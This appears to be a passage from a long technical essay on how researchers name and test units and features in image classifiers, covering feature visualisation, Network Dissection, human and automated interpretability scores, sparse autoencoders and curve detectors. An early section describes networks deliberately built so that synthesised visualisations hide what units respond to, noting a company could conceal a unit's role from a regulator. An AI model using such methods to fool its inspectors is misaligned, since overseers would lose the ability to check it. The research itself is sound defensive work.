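You can learn very little about a function from its highest point. Suppose two units have values between 0 and 10, and the same synthesised picture of feathers takes both to 10. On photographs of feathers, one has a value of 8 and the other 1. Someone who looked only at the synthesised picture would name both units "feathers". Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). Even if people know exactly which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest values, no method of interpreting those pictures is guaranteed to predict the unit's value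 on a new image better than guessing the midpoint of those two values. For most kinds of function the paper covers, including neural networks, people can't even be sure which extreme the new value is closer to.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the units in real networks have misleading maxima.

### A network built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the synthesised pictures have nothing to do with what the units normally respond to. They started with InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and two units from its last layer. Call them F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised picture. This is an easy distinction because synthesis begins with noise and the picture never looks much like a photograph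 along the way. Three more units combine these outputs, in effect as follows:

B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. With invented values for D and F and a k of 1,000, the circuit works like this:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
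| Synthesised feathers | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesised doughnut | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

On photographs, A detects feathers and doesn't respond to doughnuts. But a program that synthesises a picture to maximise A will produce a doughnut, because E is 0 from the first step, so only D can raise A.

The researchers repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that synthesising a picture for one unit produced another unit's picture. They could also make the synthesised picture any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was wrong 0.51% of the time.

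A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that synthesised pictures usually excite units much more than photographs do. In another network, ResNet-50, the researchers added a term to each unit in one layer. The term stays at zero when the unit's activity is in the range that photographs produce, and dominates above that range. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical synthesised pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

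Researchers built these circuits deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. They matter most when one organisation inspects another's network. A company could in principle hide what a unit does from a regulator who relied on synthesised pictures, though Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether this will ever be a realistic threat.

### Whether both kinds of picture take the same path

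Geirhos and colleagues devised a different test for ordinary networks. In the doctored network, photographs and synthesised pictures reach unit A through different units. If synthesised pictures explain how an ordinary network handles photographs, both kinds of image should activate much the same units on the way to the output.

They tested this on the unaltered InceptionV1, using the units of its last layer, where training has already settled what each unit should respond to. For each earlier layer, they measured how similar the activity was for two inputs, using a rank correlation. They then placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

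score = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the similarity between photographs of a class, such as cats, and the synthesised picture for that class. s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If s were 0.32, s_same 0.50 and s_different 0.30, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the synthesised cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

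The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is expected, since a synthesised picture has unusual colours and textures. But the scores stayed low even in layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should share those parts with real cats.

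This evidence comes from a normal network, and it undermines the use of synthesised pictures to explain how the network recognises a cat in a photograph. It doesn't show that the names people take from them are wrong. The last-layer units in the test do detect their classes, so a picture can suggest the right name even if the network processes it abnormally. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one way of synthesising pictures. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the network processes a picture normally, because similar activity in a layer can arise in different ways. Their advice seems right: people should use synthesised pictures to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and should always look at photographs too.

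### Matching activity to labelled regions

People disagree about what a group of pictures has in common, and looking at every unit takes a long time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming by comparing each unit with regions that people had already labelled. They combined several collections into one, called Broden, in which labels for objects, parts, materials and colours apply to individual pixels, and those for scenes and textures to whole images. The program tests a unit against all 1,197 labels:

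1. **Threshold.** The program records the unit's value at every position in every image and finds the level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
2. **Mask.** It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the pixels at or above that level.
3. **Comparison.** For each label, it compares the marked pixels with the labelled ones, over all images that have labels of the same category.
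4. **Name.** If the best match is good enough, the unit gets that label as its name.

The measure of a match is intersection over union:

IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked, labelled or both

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 3,000 pixels "lamp", and 400 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 400/3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 10,000 pixels and the label covers 10,000, an overlap of 770 is enough, so more than 92% of the pixels the unit marks can lie outside the label. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

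The fixed 0.5% cutoff causes the opposite problem for common things. Suppose sky covers 20% of all the pixels in a set of fully labelled images, and one unit responds perfectly to sky. The program marks only the strongest 0.5% of positions and ignores the weaker activity that covers the rest of the sky, so the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.20, or 0.025, and the unit gets no name.

The program also keeps only the best label for each unit, even if several pass the cut-off, so it would list a unit that responds to both lamps and umbrellas under only one of them. It can only use labels that are in Broden. In one example from Bau and colleagues, the program gave the name "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had named "horizontal lines". Only a detector of horizontal lines should also respond to a photograph of window blinds.

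To check the names, people looked at 15 images for each unit, with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the highest layer of a network trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of names written by humans. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the program's names and 82% of the human-written ones. These percentages describe the easier units, because they exclude units for which people had not agreed with the human-written name (62 of 256 in the highest layer). People also judged the names only on the regions with the strongest activity, so a name could be accepted even if the unit responded to something else at lower activity.

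Bau and colleagues then tested whether it makes sense to name single units. They took the 256 units of the highest layer and mixed them by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. A network can undo a rotation exactly in its next step, so the rotation doesn't reduce accuracy. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In this network, the original units were much easier to name than random mixtures of them.

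### How well people predict a unit

Someone who understands what activates a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activity. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online workers. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. The workers had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

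Each worker saw one kind of reference picture, or none. Two of the researchers also did the task, to estimate how well a careful expert could do:

| Reference pictures | Online workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthesised pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthesised pictures | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
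| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. Synthesised pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though synthesised pictures are supposed to be good for separating an eye from a face. Some of the workers' success required no knowledge of the unit. They could always choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, or always choose the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture, and either rule gave 63%. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group had asked people which of two different photographs activated a unit more strongly, and photographs were better references than synthesised pictures for that task.

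Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but on most units they did about as well as guessing or slightly better. A square of fixed size is also a crude tool, since it may cover only part of what matters or include some of the surroundings. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. The result therefore suggests that nine pictures, of either kind, usually didn't give people enough information to locate the cause, not that the units have no clear meaning.

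Experiments like this are slow and expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the people with a program called DreamSim, which estimates how similar two images look to humans. They used the earlier and easier task. The program gets some photographs that excite a unit strongly and some that excite it least, then has to decide which of two new photographs belongs with the strong group. For each new photograph q, it calculates

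Δ(q) = mean similarity to the strong group − mean similarity to the weak group

The difference between the two photographs' Δ values determines the probability of a correct choice:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ₁ − Δ₂) / 0.16))

where Δ₁ belongs to the photograph that does excite the unit. If Δ₁ is 0.3 and Δ₂ is −0.1, p is 0.92. The average of p over 20 such pairs is the unit's machine interpretability score. (The printed formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. No unit could then score above 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99, so this is presumably a misprint.)

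The score correlated at 0.80 with human results for 767 units, and even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82 because of noise in the human results. The researchers also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest before any person had seen them, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). When they followed one network through training, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that a network first learns simple features that people recognise easily, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

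GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, had the highest average of all, although people had reached only 67% on it in the test with covered squares. The two results are compatible because the tasks test different things. If a unit's strongest photographs all show sheep on grass, anyone can pick out another photograph of a sheep on grass, and the unit gets a high score. But people may still not know whether the unit will respond to a sheep on a beach. A high score means that the strongest photographs look alike, and the name could still refer to the wrong thing in them.

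### Mixed units and sparse autoencoders

Some units respond most strongly to photographs that don't look alike. The best-known example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, or mixed. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

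A hypothetical layer of two neurons can represent three properties. A car produces the values (1, 0), a horse (0, 1) and a cat (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is mixed because it responds to both cars and cats. But a later stage can detect cats by checking whether the two values add up to more than 1.2, since the sum is 1.4 for a cat and only 1 for a car or a horse. A photograph of a horse beside a car gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2, so the later stage would wrongly detect a cat. The arrangement works well only if cars and horses rarely appear together.

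If superposition is the explanation, the meaningful units are combinations of neurons, and researchers have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It turns a layer's activity, h, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

where W contains one pattern of neurons for each entry of z, no entry is negative, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages activity in z. In the example, the program could rebuild the cat's (0.7, 0.7) from 0.7 of the car pattern plus 0.7 of the horse pattern, at a cost of 1.4λ. If it has a separate cat pattern, the cost is only λ, so training favours one entry for cats. Someone still has to name that entry, usually by looking at the images that excite it most, and this leaves the same things unseen as before.

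The evidence that this helps with image networks is mixed. Klindt and colleagues looked for better directions in one layer of a ResNet-50 by grouping similar patterns of activity. The images that most strongly activated one of these directions were more alike than those that most strongly activated a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder did worse on this measure than the grouping. When Zimmermann and colleagues later compared original layers with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, they found no systematic difference in machine interpretability scores.

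### Single neurons reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who made the cat-and-car neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

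This name is better than "cats and cars" because it covers cases that the old one leaves out, and because a rounded cat toy or an unusually pointed shoe could prove it wrong. The example also shows how much calling a feature "mixed" depends on the names people think of. Two things that look unrelated to a person may share a contour, and Network Dissection would not have found this shared contour unless its labels included V shapes.

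Cammarata studied language models as well as the image model InceptionV1 and retrained versions of it over a 300-fold range of sizes. The last layer of the original had almost no interpretable neurons. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions seemed to have broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things.

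That can be consistent with InceptionV1's first place among 835 models, because the automated comparison left out each network's first and last layers, and a high score required only similar-looking photographs. Cammarata's percentages depend on a researcher's judgement of what counts as one concept.

For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the figures for the two models aren't comparable. According to the Hindustan Times article, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This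 is a closer comparison with the 2023 result because the model is the same, so most of the change must come from better tools or a different standard.

The main dispute is over what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, and it makes the combination less arbitrary. But the neuron still has no single target property that a short name could describe, and someone who named it "iy" would fail to predict its response to "do it yourself".

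The estimate also depends on how much weak activity it includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activity matters in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in one type of layer, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. If image networks behave the same way, looking only at strong activity is less risky than it seems, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that really are mixed.

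Other recent work on single neurons covers only language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders did. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

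One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" to the output when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the texts that activate it would probably think it responds to a mix of unrelated topics, and an automatic description of those texts doesn't mention John. All three ways of naming image units have the same limitation, because they start from what activates the unit and leave out what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

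## Scoring whether a name fits a feature

To test a unit's name, researchers need two lists. One records the unit's activity on each image in a collection, and the other records whether the named property is present. A score then measures how well the lists agree. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit this pattern, although they look very different. Network Dissection takes its presence list from labelled pixels and scores the agreement by intersection over union. Other studies show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the name fits. Their answers form the presence list, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

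### A unit for pets

Suppose a collection has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the first three. There are two simple ways to check a name. The top-image check asks what share of the images that activate the unit show the property. The property check asks what share of the images that show the property activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues compare four possible names:

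| Name | Top-image check | Property check | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on the top-image check because all three active images show animals. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on the property check because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only intersection over union scores "pet" higher than the other three names.

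Most studies with human raters use something close to the top-image check because it spares people from labeling the thousands of images that leave the unit inactive. The raters who checked Network Dissection's names used a similar method, so their approval does little to rule out names that are too general.

The paper calls the top-image check "recall" and the property check "precision", because it treats the unit's activity as the truth and the name as a prediction of it. Researchers who think of the unit as a classifier for the property treat the property as the truth, so they call the top-image check "precision" and the property check "recall". A unit with "high precision" may therefore have passed either check, depending on which convention is used.

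### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any score should pass. Both start with a unit and its correct presence list. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the "present" entries, which imitates a name that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random "present" entries until their number doubles, which imitates a name that is too general. Either change makes the list a worse description of the unit, so the score should fall. They counted a score as passing if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

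They tried 18 scores on real units from image and language models, and on ideal units that matched a property exactly. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top-image check | 98.7% | 0.0% |
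| Property check | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Area under the ordinary (ROC) curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in mean activity | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Most of the failures happen because the properties people name are rare. Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 contain lizards and a unit responds to exactly those 10. The extra-labels test marks 10 more images as lizards. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because the labels on the other 9,990 images are still correct, and the area under the ROC curve falls only to 0.9995. But intersection over union falls to 10/20, or 0.5, and correlation falls to about 0.71. When a property was present in more than a tenth of the images, every score except the top-image check could detect extra labels.

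The way researchers choose images can also make a good scoring method unreliable. To save money, many studies calculate the correlation on a sample in which half the images activate the unit strongly and half are random. In the lizard example, 25 random images have only about a 1 in 40 chance of including any of the 10 wrongly labelled ones. With this kind of sample, the correlation fell for only 60.3% of units in the extra-labels test.

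A good score must pass both tests, but passing them isn't enough. The group therefore also tested how well each score picked out the right name for units whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87. Intersection over union and F1, which always rank names identically, reached 0.81. The property check reached 0.80, even though it had failed the missing-labels test, and the top-image check reached 0.67. Correlation probably has an advantage because it uses the unit's actual values, while intersection over union needs a threshold that turns them into "active" or "inactive". A weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's values. These rankings may not carry over to units in the middle of a network, where nobody knows the right names.

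### Errors in the presence list

A good score is unreliable if the presence list, which records which images contain the named property, is inaccurate. The list may come from an existing labelled dataset, from paid workers, from another network that predicts which properties an image contains, or from the instructions used to generate the images.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that about 13% of paid workers' individual answers were wrong, even for clear properties such as "lizard". This error rate makes their labels very unreliable for rare properties. If 10 of 10,000 images showed lizards, a worker would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 other images. A unit that detected lizards perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.07 with the worker's labels.

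Asking several workers helps, and the group combined their answers using Bayes' rule. If two workers both see a lizard, the probability that there is one is

p = 0.87² × q / (0.87² × q + 0.13² × (1 − q))

where q is the probability before anyone looked. With a q of 1%, p is only 31%. With a q of 50%, it is 98%. The researchers took q from SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, so two "yes" answers counted for more on an image that SigLIP also considered likely to contain a lizard.

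They also reduced the number of images that people had to label. Their program mostly picks images whose labels are likely to affect the correlation, based on the unit's activity and SigLIP's prediction. To correct for this selection, an image that is 20 times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a twentieth of the weight. The usual mixture of top and random images has no such correction. Having three workers label every image would have cost about $600 per name. With two workers and 90 images, scoring a name cost 72 cents, with an expected error of 12 to 16% in the correlation.

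The group then compared five automatic naming methods on 100 units from each of two image networks. The best method, Linear Explanations, had average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24. It might have had an unfair advantage because it had also used SigLIP to choose its names. When the researchers left SigLIP out of q, it still came first, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.15. Two newer methods based on large language models did worse, perhaps because they describe only the images that activate a unit most.

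A correlation of 0.2 means the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activity. This probably understates how well the names fit, because workers' errors lower the correlation and a yes-or-no property can't match every gradation of activity. But the fit is still much weaker than people tend to assume when they see a unit labelled "lizard".

### Generating images from the name

Instead of searching for images that contain a property, researchers can ask an image generator for them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use this to check names before accepting them. Their method has three stages:

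1. **Select.** The program keeps units whose strongest activity is far above their typical activity. In the main experiments, the 99th percentile had to be at least 10 times the median.
2. **Hypothesise.** It takes the 20 images that activate the unit most, crops them to the most active region and sorts the crops into groups. For each group, a network that matches images with text picks two names from a fixed list.
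3. **Verify.** An image generator makes new pictures from each name. The program counts how many push the unit above the level that it exceeds on only 1% of ordinary images.

For one unit, the top images suggested two possible names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the unit strongly, compared with 98% of the images of curly coats, so the program could reject "small round beards".

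In a ResNet-50 network, the accepted names had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of this difference comes from the calculation, which discards names that score below the initial mean and averages the rest. If four names had rates of 98%, 90%, 50% and 26%, this would raise the average from 66% to 94% without improving any name. Without the verification stage, the method reached 72.9%. That is a fairer figure to compare with 57.9%, although it still benefits from leaving out units with no clear preference.

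The activation rate is also a form of the property check, so it favours names that are too specific. For the pets unit, generated dogs would get a rate of 100%, which would not lead the program to replace "dog" with "pet". Researchers could compare the generated pictures with a collection of ordinary photographs, but some of those photographs also contain dogs, so the presence list would have missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images for the property check and people for the top-image check, then combining the results into F1.

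Even if most images of the named property activate a unit, this means little unless other images activate it much less often. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested names on images from a Google search and confirmed the names of 32 of 64 units, requiring that at least 80% of the images of the named property activate the unit. The unit named "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of images of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of other images. At those rates, if 1% of the photographs in a collection showed snowy mountains, fewer than 2% of the photographs that activated the unit would show one.

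### Curve detectors

When a property is simple enough to draw, researchers can make their own images and know exactly what each one contains. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that some units of InceptionV1 detect curves, each at its own orientation, and gave seven kinds of evidence:

1. Pictures synthesised to excite a unit as much as possible show curves.
2. Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain less perfect ones.
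3. Drawn curves excite it only near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one unit, its activity fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the unit combine simpler line and curve detectors along an arc.
6. Later units that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
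7. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to detect curves, the result behaves much like the original.

The first four concern what activates the unit, and the next two concern its connections to the rest of the network, which the methods based on top images leave out. The group acknowledged that something else might also activate the units, but only rarely or weakly.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether certain units detect curves by using tuning curves, which are graphs of a unit's activity as one property of the image changes. Each unit's activity has a single bump when plotted against orientation, and together the bumps cover nearly the full circle. The researchers also drew curves that varied in both orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing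 the colour of the curves or filling them in made little difference, which the researchers took as evidence that the units respond to curves in general.

Drawings can also test a rival name. Since the units tolerate a wide range of curvatures, they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line was aligned with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Its peak activity rose as they rounded the corner into an arc. "Curve" therefore fits better than "anything at this orientation". However, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could alter the units' activity by several standard deviations.

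The results for photographs were less clear. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches without seeing how active the unit was. Nearly all the patches that strongly activated the unit contained curves, but strong activity is rare, and clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activity. The group attributed the rest to noise and to labelling mistakes, since pictures of what had activated the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They wrote that in these cases the unit seemed to be a "superhuman curve detector".

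That may be right, but defending a name this way is risky, because any image that contradicts the name can be dismissed as a labelling error. The pictures are not independent evidence either, because the program synthesises them from units in the previous layer, which includes simpler curve detectors. The drawn curves are more convincing because nobody has to judge whether they contain a curve. The group did not report a precision-recall curve for the photographs because labelling errors would have dominated it, as they do in the lizard example.

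Testing a unit with drawn curves doesn't always reveal the best name for it. One unit in a later layer responded to upward curves and, oddly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers preferred to think of it as a detector of tilted circles. Another family of units responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. These units often fire at the edges of objects, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that they also fire where the level of detail changes without an object's edge, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong name.

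Researchers have since used the same drawings to test features from sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found sparse autoencoder features that respond to curves at orientations in the gaps between those of the original neurons.

Drawings could also help settle the dispute about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from synthesised pictures that it responded to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to anything cats and cars have in common. Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V-shaped contour found in both. Plain drawings of that contour, with no fur or metal, would test Cammarata's explanation directly.

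### Changing one property of a photograph

Most properties are harder to draw than a curve, but image editors can now add or remove them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used one to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property. They used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and background stay the same. In another, an umbrella disappears from a street scene. An automatic classifier and a person checked the edits.

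First, the researchers matched autoencoder features to properties that people had labelled in ordinary photographs, using F1. Because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, they allowed up to three features per property and counted the property as detected if any of them was active. They then measured how the matched features responded to the edits:

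score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

Δ is the share of pairs in which the features for a property switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose that in 100 pairs a plain breast becomes spotted. The features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_added is 0.35. The features for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 30, so Δ_removed is −0.20, and the score is 0.55.

As a control, they ran the same tests on an autoencoder with random weights, whose features shouldn't mean anything. The F1 match fell clearly and the editing score fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how alike the images that activate a feature look, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones.

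A good match did not guarantee the right response to an edit. With one common type of autoencoder trained on bird photographs, increasing the number of features improved the match, but the editing score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, most of the largest autoencoders responded less well to edits than smaller ones, even though their matches were as good or better. A larger set of features is more likely to include one that happens to coincide with "spotted breast" in the photographs, perhaps because it responds to a species or a habitat. Editing only the breast helps show whether the feature responds to the spots or to something that tends to appear with them. The test still depends on the original labels, since a wrong presence list can lead the researchers to choose the wrong features before they edit anything.

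### Predicting activity from a name

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, score names without a list of labelled properties. They divide each image into 16 patches, and one model writes a caption for every patch. A language model receives the captions from five images that activate a feature strongly, along with the feature's activity on each patch, and proposes a name. It then receives captions from ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and predicts the feature's activity from the name. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

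The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. When the researchers shuffled the captions among patches in one of these combinations, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions described. The researchers also asked 16 people to name two features and predict their activity. The people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87 because there were so few images.

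The scores did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of a good autoencoder, including the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is enough on its own to show that people can interpret the features. That seems right, but it applies to their own score too. Their score uses a mixture of top and random images. Correlation failed the extra-labels test because of such a mixture, so a name that is too general may score well. This could matter here because the language model proposed many generic names. The inactive patches within the top images provide some protection, since a name that fits every patch would wrongly predict activity there. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the captions may have omitted whatever the feature responds to.

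### Stating the conditions of a measurement

All these results depend on which images the researchers used, and a single score doesn't show how much. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) argues that reading a concept from neurons counts as a measurement only if the researcher states the population of inputs, the unit of measurement, evidence that the result comes from the model and, for comparisons across training, the smallest change the method can detect. Wilam's experiments use a language model for code, OpenCoder-1.5B, but the design doesn't depend on text.

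To find the neurons that respond to a "for" loop in the programming language Python, a program generates three sets of inputs. Set A contains loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Set C is ordinary code. Everything else, such as variable names and length, varies about as often as it does in real programs, and the program records each choice. For each neuron, the result is

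(mean activity on A − mean activity on B) / σ

where σ is the neuron's usual spread on set C at the same kind of position. If a neuron averages 3 on loops and 2 on other uses of the word, and its usual spread is 0.5, the result is 2. The results for all 147,456 neurons together form the profile.

Wilam then generates sets A and B a second time and uses the difference between the two resulting profiles as the noise unit, in which all other differences between profiles are measured. Changing the proportions of the surrounding code moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, so the choice of inputs mattered more than chance did. During training, the profiles of nearly every construct moved by more than one noise unit between consecutive saved versions of the model, some only 1,000 steps apart. In one of nine preliminary checks, Wilam shuffled the labels of sets A and B. The real profiles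 were at least seven times as large as 95% of those from shuffled labels.

The 5% of neurons that responded most to "for" in a loop shared about a quarter of their members with the 5% that responded most to "for" in a comprehension, a different construction. Chance alone would produce a 5% overlap, and two independent measurements of the same loop overlapped by 87%. The two uses therefore have something in common, but a neuron named after the word "for" would often have the wrong name.

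The same design could test the border score from the mole classifier. Set A would contain moles with ragged borders, set B moles with smooth borders but the same range of sizes, cameras and lighting, and set C ordinary photographs from the clinic. Matching A and B would be the difficult part. In Wilam's experiment, for all eight constructs where such a mismatch was possible, including loops, the code around the target differed between the two sets by more than the design allowed. If the ragged moles were still larger on average, some of the difference in the border score could come from their size.

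## Changing images and features to see what the classifier uses

A feature can be accurately named and still play no part in a classifier's decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet one unit learned to respond to airplanes. On photographs from a different collection, a threshold on this unit distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy. This is good evidence that the unit tracks airplanes, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise an airfield.

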